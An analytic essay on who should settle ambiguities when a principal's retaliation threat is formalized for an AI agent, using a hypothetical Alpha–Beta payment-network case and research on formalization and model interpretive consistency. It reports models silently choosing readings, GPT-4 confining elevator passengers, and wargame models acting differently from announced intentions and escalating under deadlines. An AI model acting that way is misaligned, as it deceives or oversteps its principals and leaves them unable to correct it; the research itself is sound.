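# Who should resolve ambiguities when an AI agent's retaliation conditions are turned into formal rules

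## What a retaliation condition is and how formalizing it exposes ambiguity

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to punish it. States do this with armies, and companies do it with contract terms and lawsuits. An AI agent (software that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision) can also carry out a threat. The principal is the person or body whose threat it is, and the counterparty is the human or AI the principal wants to deter. A translator turns the principal's words into a formal rule for the agent. The translator may be an engineer, a lawyer working with one, or a separate AI model. The most important part of the threat here is the retaliation condition, which states which action by the counterparty triggers retaliation by the agent.

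An unconditional threat deters nobody, because the counterparty gains nothing by behaving well. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) describes a threat's deterrent value as proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. For an agent that retaliates after 90% of provocations and 30% of the time when there was none, the difference is 60 percentage points. For an agent that retaliates after 75% of provocations and 2% of the time when there was none, it is 73 points, so the second agent deters better even though it punishes less often.

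Myerson also doubts that anyone can write the condition down exactly, because no finite number of words fixes the precise boundary of what a government wants, and an adversary may find a way to satisfy the words while doing equal harm. Myerson advises stating general principles and relying on a sympathetic audience to interpret them. Formalization instead rewrites the condition as a logical formula or program that gives a definite yes or no in every case it covers, with no sympathetic interpretation unless someone builds it in.

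People may want the program anyway. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, acting on conditions too complex for an ordinary contract, and that a threat may be believable only if no human can stop it. As a warning, they cite the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer give orders. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard, after operators who had a minute to override the system trusted it instead.

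Researchers have studied parts of this problem in software requirements, law and conflict between states, but applying their findings to an AI agent's threat is an inference.

### Alpha, Beta and a case that divides two readings

Suppose a company, Alpha, tells its agent, "If Beta seriously attacks our payment network, cut Beta off for 30 days." Beta is another company that depends on its connection to Alpha. The instruction is clear enough for a conversation, but someone translating it into a formal rule will find that it allows several readings, or precise meanings. Here are two readings and an event to test them on.

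| | R1 | R2 | The event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | at least 30 minutes | at least 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Whose acts count as Beta's | staff and contractors | staff only | a contractor |
| Confidence in the attribution | at least 70% | at least 90% | 80% |

The agent cuts Beta off for a month under R1 and does nothing under R2. The event is therefore a distinguishing case, a concrete situation in which two readings give opposite answers.

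This particular case differs on all three clauses at once, which limits what anyone can learn from it. The two versions of each clause can combine in eight ways. If Alpha looks at the event and answers "yes, retaliate", only R1 survives out of the eight. If Alpha answers "no", seven remain, and nobody knows whether the objection was to the length, the contractor or the evidence. Three narrower cases separate all eight:

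- a 40-minute outage by Beta's staff at 95% confidence;
- a 90-minute outage by a contractor at 95%;
- a 90-minute outage by staff at 80%.

Checking whether readers disagree about cases is a better test of ambiguity than examining the wording. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define a rule's ambiguity as the disagreement among readers about how it applies to concrete cases. If a share *x* of readers would answer yes in a given case, the score for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). An even split on the contractor's outage would score 1, and agreement among nine readers out of ten would score 0.36. To find hard cases, they give a language model two similar policies and instruct it to invent situations that comply with one and violate the other. They also built a set of policies with a misleading tone, in which the decisively worded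 ones divide readers and the loosely worded ones do not. Scoring by cases distinguished the two kinds, but a model that rated the texts directly for ambiguity failed to do so.

### The kinds of ambiguity in one sentence

"Seriously" is a vague threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry explains that vague words have borderline cases, which produce competing verdicts. For example, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls borderline cases "inquiry resistant" because more facts do not settle them. If Alpha learns that the outage lasted 40 minutes and 12 seconds, it still cannot tell whether the outage was serious. Someone has to choose a cutoff, because there is none to discover. A special rule for borderline cases would not easily solve the problem, since it is also unclear where the borderline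 region begins.

The name "Beta" is less precise than it looks, because it could cover staff, contractors, subsidiaries, or an AI agent that Beta has hired. This ambiguity is separate from the problem of finding the culprit. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recall that in 1998 the US Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that were the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Better investigation fixed that mistake, but it would not fix Alpha's problem, because Alpha can know exactly which contractor typed the command and still not know whether that contractor counts as "Beta".

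The verb "attack" is also ambiguous, since it may mean an attempt or only a success. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported to the FBI what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database, but the intruders turned out to be hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate one. A rule triggered by attempts would have had to deal with that event, while a rule that requires an outage would not.

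A thirty-minute threshold could mean one unbroken outage or a total over a day. Under the first reading, Beta could cause twelve five-minute outages without triggering retaliation. Strategists call such step-by-step encroachment salami tactics. *credible commitments*, a text on deterrence hosted by the University of California San Diego, describes a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin by this method. A division moves in to "keep things calm", then the road to the city closes, then East Germany offers supplies. At each step, the Americans could plausibly conclude that it is not an invasion.

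A retaliation condition can be ambiguous because it leaves out a logical connective. If the payment network handles both cards and bank transfers, the rule must specify whether one of them has to fail or both. The word "if" causes more trouble. In formal logic, "if Beta attacks, cut Beta off" is false only when Beta attacks and the agent doesn't cut Beta off, so an agent that cuts Beta off for no reason still satisfies it. Myerson's subtraction shows why Alpha must have meant "if and only if". A translator who writes the ordinary implication omits the part of the threat that says Beta won't be cut off unless it attacks.

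Finally, Alpha's sentence doesn't specify a standard of proof. Because the agent acts on evidence, the formal rule must include some standard, even if it is only "whenever the log names Beta". Philosophers would distinguish between vagueness, ambiguity and omission, and Dong and colleagues note that researchers use these words inconsistently. All three leave an agent that controls Beta's connection with two opposite orders for the same event.

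### Ambiguities that appear only when something happens

A careful reader can spot the ambiguity in "seriously" before the agent ever runs, but other ambiguities stay hidden until events expose them. Lawyers call these latent ambiguities. FindLaw's *Latent Ambiguity* defines one as an ambiguity that does not show on the face of a document and arises only from outside facts; the opposite is a patent ambiguity. In an 1864 English case, two traders had agreed on cotton that was to arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. The contract looked clear, but each trader had a different ship in mind. Alpha's condition might become ambiguous in a similar way a year after deployment, when Beta splits into two companies and one of them attacks.

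Unlike the cotton traders, who each had a ship in mind, a principal sometimes hasn't considered the case at all. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* quotes a dictionary definition of the term, which says that however tightly people define an expression, there are still possible cases in which there is no right answer to whether it applies. Suppose an AI agent that Beta rents from a third firm notices a fault in Alpha's network, tries to repair it uninvited, and brings the network down for two hours. Alpha probably never considered this. If so, questioning Alpha won't reveal what it meant, because it had no intention either way, and whoever settles the case is making a new decision.

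*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes ambiguity that enters when a rule is written from ambiguity that enters when it is applied. In one experiment, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming humans or letting them come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple asked for the lobby, and the model locked them in. When later told that time had passed, it released them, reasoning that confinement now risked more harm. The paper stresses that the model picked one plausible interpretation implicitly. Choosing a reading this way, without asking anyone or reporting that there was a choice, is a silent resolution.

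A program also resolves ambiguities without flagging them. It computes a yes or no from the variables it has, so if it has no variable for "uninvited repair", it counts the repair as an outage.

### How VERIMED finds ambiguity before deployment

Language models asked whether a sentence has patent ambiguities may flag many clear sentences too. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on programming requirements, some clear and some deliberately made ambiguous. Precision, the share of flagged requirements that really were ambiguous, stayed around 50%. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements, a model could reach that precision by flagging everything.

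Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, take an indirect route. Their system, VERIMED, has a model translate the same sentence several times and checks whether the translations mean the same thing. They tried it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. It works like this:

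1. The developers fix a vocabulary of 85 variables, such as "alarm active" or a flow rate, together with background facts (flow rates are never negative).
2. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translates one requirement into a formula five times, at a setting that lets its output vary from one attempt to the next.
3. For each pair of formulas, a solver looks for a machine state that the first allows and the second forbids, and then for the reverse. A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. If it finds no state in either direction, the two formulas are equivalent.
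4. Any state the solver does find is a distinguishing case, and the system flags the requirement.
5. The model receives these cases and rewrites the English text. The loop repeats until all five translations agree, and the user then gets the new text to review.

One of their examples is a requirement that fluid temperature stay within 33 to 40°C. The translations differed on whether to include the endpoints, and the solver returned 33°C and 40°C as the cases to examine. Given Alpha's two readings, the solver would search for an event that satisfies R1 but violates R2, such as the contractor's 40-minute outage. It would find no event that satisfies R2 but violates R1, since every event that satisfies R2 also satisfies R1.

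VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. After rewriting, it flagged none, and agreement between pairs of translations rose from 44% to 100%. The count of 12 is more reliable than the 44%, which is puzzlingly low. If 52 of the 64 requirements already had a single meaning across all samples, agreement over all pairs should have been at least 81%, and Hall and Eiers do not explain which pairs the 44% covers. They also list 14 distinct formulas for one requirement that the model translated only five times.

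The five translations agreed after the rewrite because the model had already resolved the ambiguities in the text. The requirement with 14 formulas was about a pump that delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version has the pump deliver "at exactly the set rate", which drops the volume option. Another pair of requirements set different limits for air in the line at flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL per minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. The model assigned 200 to the lower range. A clinician might have made the same choice, but the procedure did not require anyone to ask one. Agreement among the translations is therefore no evidence that the model's choices match what the original writer wanted, and Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they do not measure faithfulness to intent directly. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language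 Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) also do not assume that there is one authoritative translation, but they ask the user about a case where the candidate translations differ.

VERIMED can also miss an ambiguity if all the samples agree. Hall and Eiers expect a model to default to the reading most common in its training data. Suppose each translation independently has a 10% chance of using a less common reading. The chance that none of five translations uses it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With twenty translations, that chance falls to 12%, but adding translations won't reveal a reading the model never produces.

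The fixed vocabulary also hides some ambiguities. If the only variable for the culprit is "Beta responsible: true or false", translations of Alpha's sentence cannot differ over contractors, because whoever wrote the list of variables has already settled that question. VERIMED also represents timing only by the machine's current state, which makes "stops" hard to distinguish from "stops and remains stopped". That is a serious gap for retaliation conditions, which often depend on whether outages are continuous or repeated. Hall and Eiers do not claim that the method transfers beyond medical devices like the ones they tested. It looks useful for generating cases that a person should see, but much weaker as proof that no such cases remain.

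### False retaliation and missed retaliation

An agent that misreads a retaliation condition can make two kinds of error. A false retaliation is retaliating in a case the principal did not mean to cover, and a missed retaliation is not retaliating in a case the principal did mean to cover. If Alpha meant R2 and the agent follows R1, cutting Beta off over the contractor is a false retaliation. If Alpha meant R1 and the agent follows R2, doing nothing is a missed retaliation. Because R2 covers only some of the cases R1 covers, switching from R1 to R2 can only remove false retaliations and add missed ones.

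Errors can also come from mistaken facts, which are a separate problem from misinterpreting the condition. Baliga and colleagues list three factual mistakes in cyber conflict: seeing an attack that never happened, failing to notice one that did, and blaming the wrong party. Misinterpretation can happen even with perfect information, so Alpha could have a full recording of the contractor at work and still retaliate wrongly.

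The two errors rarely do equal harm. A false retaliation takes 30 days of business from a company that Alpha had no wish to punish, and restoring the connection does not bring back the customers who left. Beta may also have an automated threat of its own, which the retaliation could trigger. After a missed retaliation, Alpha can often still act once a person has looked at the evidence. This is a reason to worry more about false retaliations, but only if someone notices the attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or internal sabotage.

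A confidence threshold implies a judgment about how bad a false retaliation is compared with a missed one, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately. Suppose the only doubt is whether Beta did it. Let *p* be the agent's confidence, *F* the loss from a false retaliation and *M* the loss from a missed one. Retaliating has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). R1's threshold of 70% is right if *F* is about 2.3 times *M*. R2's 90% is right if *F* is nine times *M*, so an engineer who types 0.9 because it feels cautious has chosen that ratio for Alpha.

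The calculation treats Beta's behaviour as fixed, but deterrence is meant to change it. In Baliga and colleagues' model, seeking too much certainty about who attacked can weaken deterrence. But the best policy may be to retaliate less after an attack that is especially hard to attribute, so they do not conclude that a defender should hit back harder after every attack.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models attacks on coalitions of states that vote on whether to retaliate, but its formula also applies here. An attack is worthwhile when *R* < *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *R* is the probability of retaliation after an attack, *B* is what the attacker gains if nobody retaliates, and *C* is what it loses if somebody does. If Beta would gain 1 and stands to lose 3, any *R* above 25% deters it. Under R2, however, *R* is zero for anything Beta does through a contractor,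 so a harsher punishment would not deter Beta from attacking that way.

Aambø's formula sets the payoff of behaving well at zero. If Beta also faces retaliation with probability *Q* when it has done nothing, its expected payoff from behaving well is −*QC*, and attacking is the better choice when *R* < (*B* + *QC*)/(*B* + *C*). With *Q* at 20%, the 25% threshold in the example rises to 40%. So false retaliation harms Alpha through the damage it does, and also means Alpha must punish real attacks more reliably to get the same deterrence.

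## The case for letting the AI agent choose the reading

The agent is there when the event happens. Anyone who translates Alpha's sentence beforehand has to set a threshold for outages that nobody has seen and guess which facts will matter. The agent has a log showing a 40-minute outage, a contractor's involvement and a confidence level of 80%. It only needs to decide this one case, and it can consider facts that weren't on any list of variables, such as Beta's rented agent trying to repair the network uninvited.

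A translator can leave room for this in the formal rule. The program can send Alpha's original sentence and a description of the event to a language model, which returns a yes or no, instead of defining "seriously" as 30 or 60 minutes. The rest of the rule, such as the 30-day penalty, stays in ordinary code. This restores some of the sympathetic interpretation that Myerson wanted and formalization removes. It also helps against salami tactics, because interpreting the sentence by its purpose allows a string of short outages to be counted together.

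The agent is also fast and thorough. It can search every contract and incident report Alpha has ever written and decide in seconds, even while Alpha's managers are asleep. No engineer would search that much to interpret one adverb. The agent can also apply the same method to every event. Some lawyers make similar claims for using language models to interpret statutes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarizes their argument that a model approximates how most readers would understand a text, leaves judges less freedom to pick whichever dictionary suits them, and costs very little. Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline.

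### Three versions of agent choice

"Let the agent choose" can mean three different arrangements:

- Silent resolution: the agent picks a reading and acts. Alpha learns that Beta attacked and is now cut off, and hears nothing about contractors.
- Choose and report: the agent picks a reading, acts, and tells Alpha that it counted the contractor as Beta and would have done nothing on the narrower reading.
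- Documents only: the agent acts on a reading only if something Alpha wrote settles the point. Otherwise it leaves the question to somebody else.

Silent resolution has very few advantages over choose-and-report. Writing a report takes seconds and need not delay the retaliation. Almost any sentence is ambiguous about something, so to avoid sending the principal too many reports, the agent can report only events where another plausible reading would have reversed the outcome. Without the report, Alpha cannot correct the reading before the next event. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of a park that bans "vehicles". If someone asks a model whether an ambulance counts and gets one answer, they don't see the rival reading, which is what the dispute is about.

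Reporting also has limits. The report arrives after Beta has lost its connection, so it can't prevent the first false retaliation, only a second. It can include only the readings the model considered, and the model's account of its own reasons may not be trustworthy. The documents-only version avoids some of these problems by giving the agent less to decide.

### Looking for the answer in the principal's documents

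Software engineers have a working method for something close to the documents-only version. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, deal with requirements that people read differently because they know different things. "Real-time analytics" might mean milliseconds to a software engineer and daily updates to a manager. Their system works as follows:

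1. A language model picks out the terms in a requirement that could have several meanings and writes a question about each. For "regular reports", it asks how often.
2. The system divides the specification into short passages and retrieves the five that are closest in meaning to the requirement and its question.
3. The model checks whether any of these passages answers the question. If every question has an answer, the system treats the requirement as clear.
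4. If some question has no answer, the system searches three collections of Wikipedia articles. The smallest stands in for a novice's knowledge and the largest for an expert's. If it finds one passage in each collection such that all three are similar enough, it treats the requirement as clear. Otherwise it flags the requirement as ambiguous.
5. For each flagged requirement, the model proposes a clearer wording, based on the specification and the "expert" collection. A human analyst has to check it.

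Nair and Anish tried this on two US transport specifications with 288 requirements, 76 of which human experts had marked as ambiguous. The best of four small models reached a recall of about 0.75, averaged over the ambiguous and the clear requirements. The experts gave most of the proposed wordings high marks, but some wordings changed the meaning. One requirement was for a road-data system to calculate "measures of effectiveness". The model changed this to measures of daylight in lux, which lighting designers use for buildings. Another requirement was for the system to archive cached data, and the model added a minimum retention period of one week.

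For a retaliation condition, steps 1 to 3 are useful and the Wikipedia search in steps 4 and 5 is dangerous. An encyclopedia can show how people talk about serious outages, but not what Alpha meant. The system can also miss an ambiguity when the passages it retrieves are similar. It missed one in a requirement about detecting "data submission errors" because all three collections returned passages that were vague in the same way.

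Suppose Alpha's incident manual defines a serious outage as one lasting at least 60 minutes. The contractor's outage lasted 40, so the agent can hold back without deciding whether contractors count as Beta. If the manual says 30 minutes, the outage is serious and the agent still needs an answer about contractors, so under the documents-only version it has to pass that question on. The agent also has to check what the definition was for. A threshold Alpha wrote to decide when customers get refunds is weak evidence about when Alpha wants to cut off another company for a month.

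A model may find the right document and still not use it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that judge whether content is safe, and found that they kept most of their verdicts when given new information. They changed their verdicts more readily when the case involved less familiar words, and they reacted to irrelevant context about as much as to relevant context. "Attack" and "serious" are very familiar words, so the agent may stick to its own reading of them despite the manual. Alpha could easily test for this by giving the agent the same case twice, a 40-minute outage caused by Beta's own staff, once with a manual that sets the threshold at 30 minutes and once with a manual that sets it at 60. If the agent gives the same answer both times, the manual is not affecting its decision.

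### How consistently models apply a rule

Several groups of researchers have tested versions of the claim that an agent applies one method to every case. Their rules covered matters such as chatbot behaviour, customer service and insurance, but none of the groups tested retaliation conditions.

The claim is best supported when the same model gets the same question again. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge Korean customer-support dialogues against written rules and repeated each request three times. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, and five of the six scored at least 0.85.

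Agreement between models from different companies was lower, at 0.71 with rules in English and 0.55 with rules in Korean. Having each model write out its reasons first raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64. In the 36 cases where a client hinted at the circumstances for an exception without stating them, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model. So each model interprets rules fairly consistently, but differently from other models. If Alpha's supplier replaces the model behind the agent, Alpha's threat may change even though nobody has edited the wording.

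Larger models given a longer rulebook also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time OpenAI's full specification of how its models should behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, but they would have agreed on a little over half if they had flagged responses at random at those rates. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for all three judges together.

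Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not carelessness. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, and the response gave a simplified teaching example. Claude passed the response because it disclosed nothing proprietary, while o3 failed it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The scenarios forced a choice between competing values, so these figures would overstate disagreement on easy cases, but ambiguous retaliation conditions also produce hard ones.

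He and colleagues had five open models apply 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, one at a time, to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Many of these rules are much vaguer than Alpha's sentence (one requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"). The models also tended to read rules broadly. When the researchers told every model to use the same method of interpretation on five of the most disputed rules, such as reading narrowly or reading for purpose, disagreement usually fell, although how much depended on the rule and the method. Alpha could likewise add an instruction on how to read its own sentence.

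In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that rewording a question could reverse a model's conclusion even when the substance stayed the same. They put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, such as whether cover for car "accessories" extends to a GPS unit damaged inside the car. They worded each dispute in nine ways, which included asking "yes or no", asking "no or yes", and asking whether the model agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered. They warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity to wording. Beta cannot edit the agent's instructions, but it may well write the incident notice that the agent reads.

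Those results come from GPT-4 and a set of open models, and the researchers scored the probabilities of the first word of each answer, which left the models no room to reason. Newer models that reason first may do better. Still, *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as judges and found that rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four of its tasks. The largest loss came when models rated how coherent a text was, and converting those ratings into a yes-or-no label removed 58.6% of that loss. This is mildly encouraging for Alpha, whose agent only has to answer yes or no. But a small shift still flips the answer for events close to the cutoff, which are the ones Alpha needs an interpreter for.

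A model's verdict on a rule can also depend on the other rules presented with it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared verdicts on a rule judged alone with verdicts on the same rule inside a full set of 57. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted by a statistically significant amount for between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be warm", where leniency does little harm.

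Together with the broad readings that He and colleagues found for single rules, this suggests that nobody can predict which way an agent will err. An agent given only Alpha's condition might read "attack" broadly and produce false retaliations, but if the same condition came late in a long list of instructions, the agent might excuse events that Alpha meant to punish. Alpha would have to test the agent with the complete instructions it will have when deployed.

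These studies weaken the argument from consistency but do not refute it. An agent that runs on one fixed model, with fixed instructions and a fixed format for describing events, could be very consistent, probably more so than a rotating staff of human duty officers. That consistency depends on Alpha keeping all three fixed.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A retaliating agent must also act on its reading. The closest evidence on AI models and threats comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at once in each turn. Each model announced its intended action and then chose its real one, which could be different.

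The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". GPT-5.2 made 241, Claude made 34 and Gemini made 10. After 77 of the threats (27%), the opponent de-escalated in the next turn. De-escalation here means a less aggressive move, since no model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so readers cannot tell from the 27% whether the threats had any effect.

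GPT-5.2's actions matched its announced intentions 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 escalated more when games had a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline.

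A threat can be ambiguous about the response as well as the condition. GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond with "appropriate measures" if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons. In the same turn, the opponent used a tactical nuclear weapon, while GPT-5.2 only signalled that it might consider using its own. Payne treats the threat as hollow. It was also impossible to break, because almost anything could count as an appropriate measure.

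These match rates compare the move a model announced with the move it made. They don't measure whether a condition came true and the promised punishment followed, so they can't tell us how often an agent would misapply Alpha's condition. The models wrote their own threats and were free to bluff, which was sometimes good strategy. Nobody asked them to judge whether an event fell under a principal's wording. The exact percentages also matter little because they come from 21 games played by models that have since been superseded.

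The simulations do show that the same model can treat its declared intentions very differently as the stakes rise or time runs out. An agent that reads Alpha's condition sensibly in a relaxed test might read it differently during a real outage with an hour left to act. Alpha should therefore include urgent, high-stakes events in its tests. The finding is also a reason to be wary of an agent that both acts for one side in the dispute and interprets the rules, since it may come to favour that side's reading.

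### Why agreement among models is not enough

Suppose Alpha solves all of these problems, so that its agent gives the same answer every time, however anyone words the question, and every other model on the market gives that answer too. Alpha still doesn't know whether the answer is what Alpha meant.

Taking a majority vote among models helps only if they err independently. Suppose 60% of principals who write a sentence like Alpha's mean to include contractors, and every model includes them. Asking a hundred models then gives the right answer for 60% of principals, the same as asking one, because they are all wrong about the other 40%. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101 such judges it is right about 98% of the time. Repeated samples from one model are far from independent, and models from different companies may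 not be independent either, because they share much of their training text.

The rule-rewriting experiment by He and colleagues shows that interpreters can agree more about a rule even as its meaning changes. Their system revised rules until twelve simulated interpreters, all run on one model, gave nearly the same verdicts. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revised version required them not to "promote or condone" these things. The disagreement score fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a response that never mentions torture satisfies the revised rule and arguably breaks the original. He and colleagues warn that such consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. VERIMED's translations likewise agreed with one another even though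 the model had already dropped an option from the text.

Defenders of agent choice can answer that agreement is still evidence. Alpha's managers are ordinary speakers of English, so a model that predicts ordinary speakers well will usually predict them too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article that favours using models to fill gaps in texts, reports that its results converged across model families, settings and prompts. It also cites Johannes Kruse, who accurately simulated 2,835 people's answers to questions about ordinary meaning.

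Other results are less encouraging. Purushothama and colleagues compared their models with 1,338 people who had judged similar insurance questions, and found a moderate correlation at best. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges assessed legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. They ranked the three experimental settings identically on every criterion, but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The human scores were an unreliable standard, because the three human annotators hardly agreed with one another on one criterion, comprehensiveness. When the annotators only had to record whether something occurred, the models matched them 96% to 98% of the time. If that pattern holds for threats, an agent would be reliable on whether there was an outage but much less reliable on whether it was serious.

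The best reply to the objection is that human interpreters guess too. An engineer who types "60 minutes" has no special access to Alpha's intentions, and neither does a lawyer whom Alpha hires. Human interpreters may even be worse. *Generative Gap Filling* found much more disagreement among people than among models, and it cites research in which judges granted parole less often as a session went on, then more often after a meal break. Requiring the agent to prove its reading correct would be unfair if an engineer's guess is accepted without proof.

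This reply works well against other interpreters, but agreement among models can hide an ambiguity from Alpha. When two engineers argue about whether contractors count, Alpha finds out that there is a question. If every model gives the same answer, Alpha gets no such warning, and if the models also resolve the ambiguity silently, it never will. Lower disagreement is therefore an advantage only if the shared answer is usually right, and it makes wrong answers harder to notice.

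The reply is much weaker against the principal. If Alpha's chief executive had a 60-minute outage in mind, the executive can say so, while everyone else has to infer it. If nobody at Alpha had anything in mind, as with the uninvited repair, there is no correct reading for the agent to miss. The complaint is then about authority, because the agent is setting Alpha's policy towards Beta and Alpha never asked it to.

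Alpha can remove that complaint by asking the agent to decide. It might write, "Use your own judgment about how long an outage has to be, but treat contractors as Beta only if Beta ordered the act." The agent could still judge badly, but it would no longer be making a decision that belonged to someone else. Even the documents-only version lets the agent decide the length, because Alpha has given it permission in writing.

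## The case for letting the translator or developer choose

A translator who has to choose a number for "seriously" discovers the ambiguity before anyone else. Alpha's executives can use the word for years without noticing that they disagree about it. The translator finds the problem weeks before the agent faces a hard case with Beta's connection at stake, and so has time to search Alpha's documents and test the rule on hypothetical outages.

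The translator also knows what a formal rule can express and what data the agent will have. If Alpha's monitoring software checks the network only every five minutes, no rule can reliably distinguish a 30-minute outage from a 33-minute one. An executive choosing a threshold probably wouldn't know about this limit.

A reading also stays fixed once it is written in code. An agent that reinterprets Alpha's sentence each time may change its verdict, but a rule that requires an outage of 60 minutes will always reject one of 40. This matters even if the translator is an AI model. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models turn an Australian telecommunications code into logical rules. The output varied between runs even with the models' randomness setting at zero and the random seed fixed. Two runs could therefore give Alpha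 two different rules, but Alpha deploys only one, so its agent applies the same rule each time.

Before deployment, the translator can test the rule on far more cases than anyone could discuss in a conversation. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that generates test cases for programs in Catala, a programming language for law. On real French and US laws, the tool produced hundreds of thousands of distinct cases in under seven hours of processor time. A lawyer still has to work out the right answer to each case by hand, as Merigoux (2022) points out in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*. Alpha would probably learn more from a few dozen events close to its thresholds than from a set that large.

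### Translators and developers

Alpha's translator works on one sentence for one principal and can read Alpha's contract with Beta. The developer, which trains the model behind many agents, never sees that sentence. Its training examples and default settings influence how the sentence is interpreted, for example whether a company's name covers its contractors when an instruction doesn't specify, or how much confidence in an attribution is enough.

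A developer can test a default on thousands of conditions, publish it, and correct it for every customer in one update. A small company that can't afford an engineer and a lawyer then gets a reading that somebody has at least thought about. But the developer's mistakes also reach every customer. Australia's "robodebt" system automated the recovery of welfare overpayments. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) recounts how legal errors in the software led the government to demand hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and how a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

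Suppose a hundred principals each hire a translator, and each translator has a 10% chance of wrongly leaving out contractors. About ten principals end up with that gap, and an adversary has to find out which ones. If a single developer with the same 10% chance of error makes the choice for all hundred, usually none of them will have the gap. But if the developer does make the mistake, they all will, and an adversary who discovers it once can use it against every one of them. Developers are better placed to write defaults that a translator can see and override than to decide what Alpha meant.

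### How far coders diverge on the same text

Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people long treated coding a law as literal translation, but that researchers now question this approach. Experiments that give several coders the same text support these doubts.

Even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed readings from an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had exact speeds and limits, but had to decide whether continuous speeding was one offence or many. Alpha's translator faces a similar question about twelve five-minute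 outages. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the programmers said afterwards that they wouldn't want to drive on roads policed this way, though one would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

Coders with legal training still differ. Witt and colleagues had three legally trained coders separately encode four sections of Australia's Copyright Act. The coders first defined terms, the basic true-or-false statements from which they would build rules, and produced 47, 60 and 106 of them for the same text. Before a second week of encoding, they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, and then separately encoded three other sections.

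| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4% | 58% |
| Rules | 0% | 1% |
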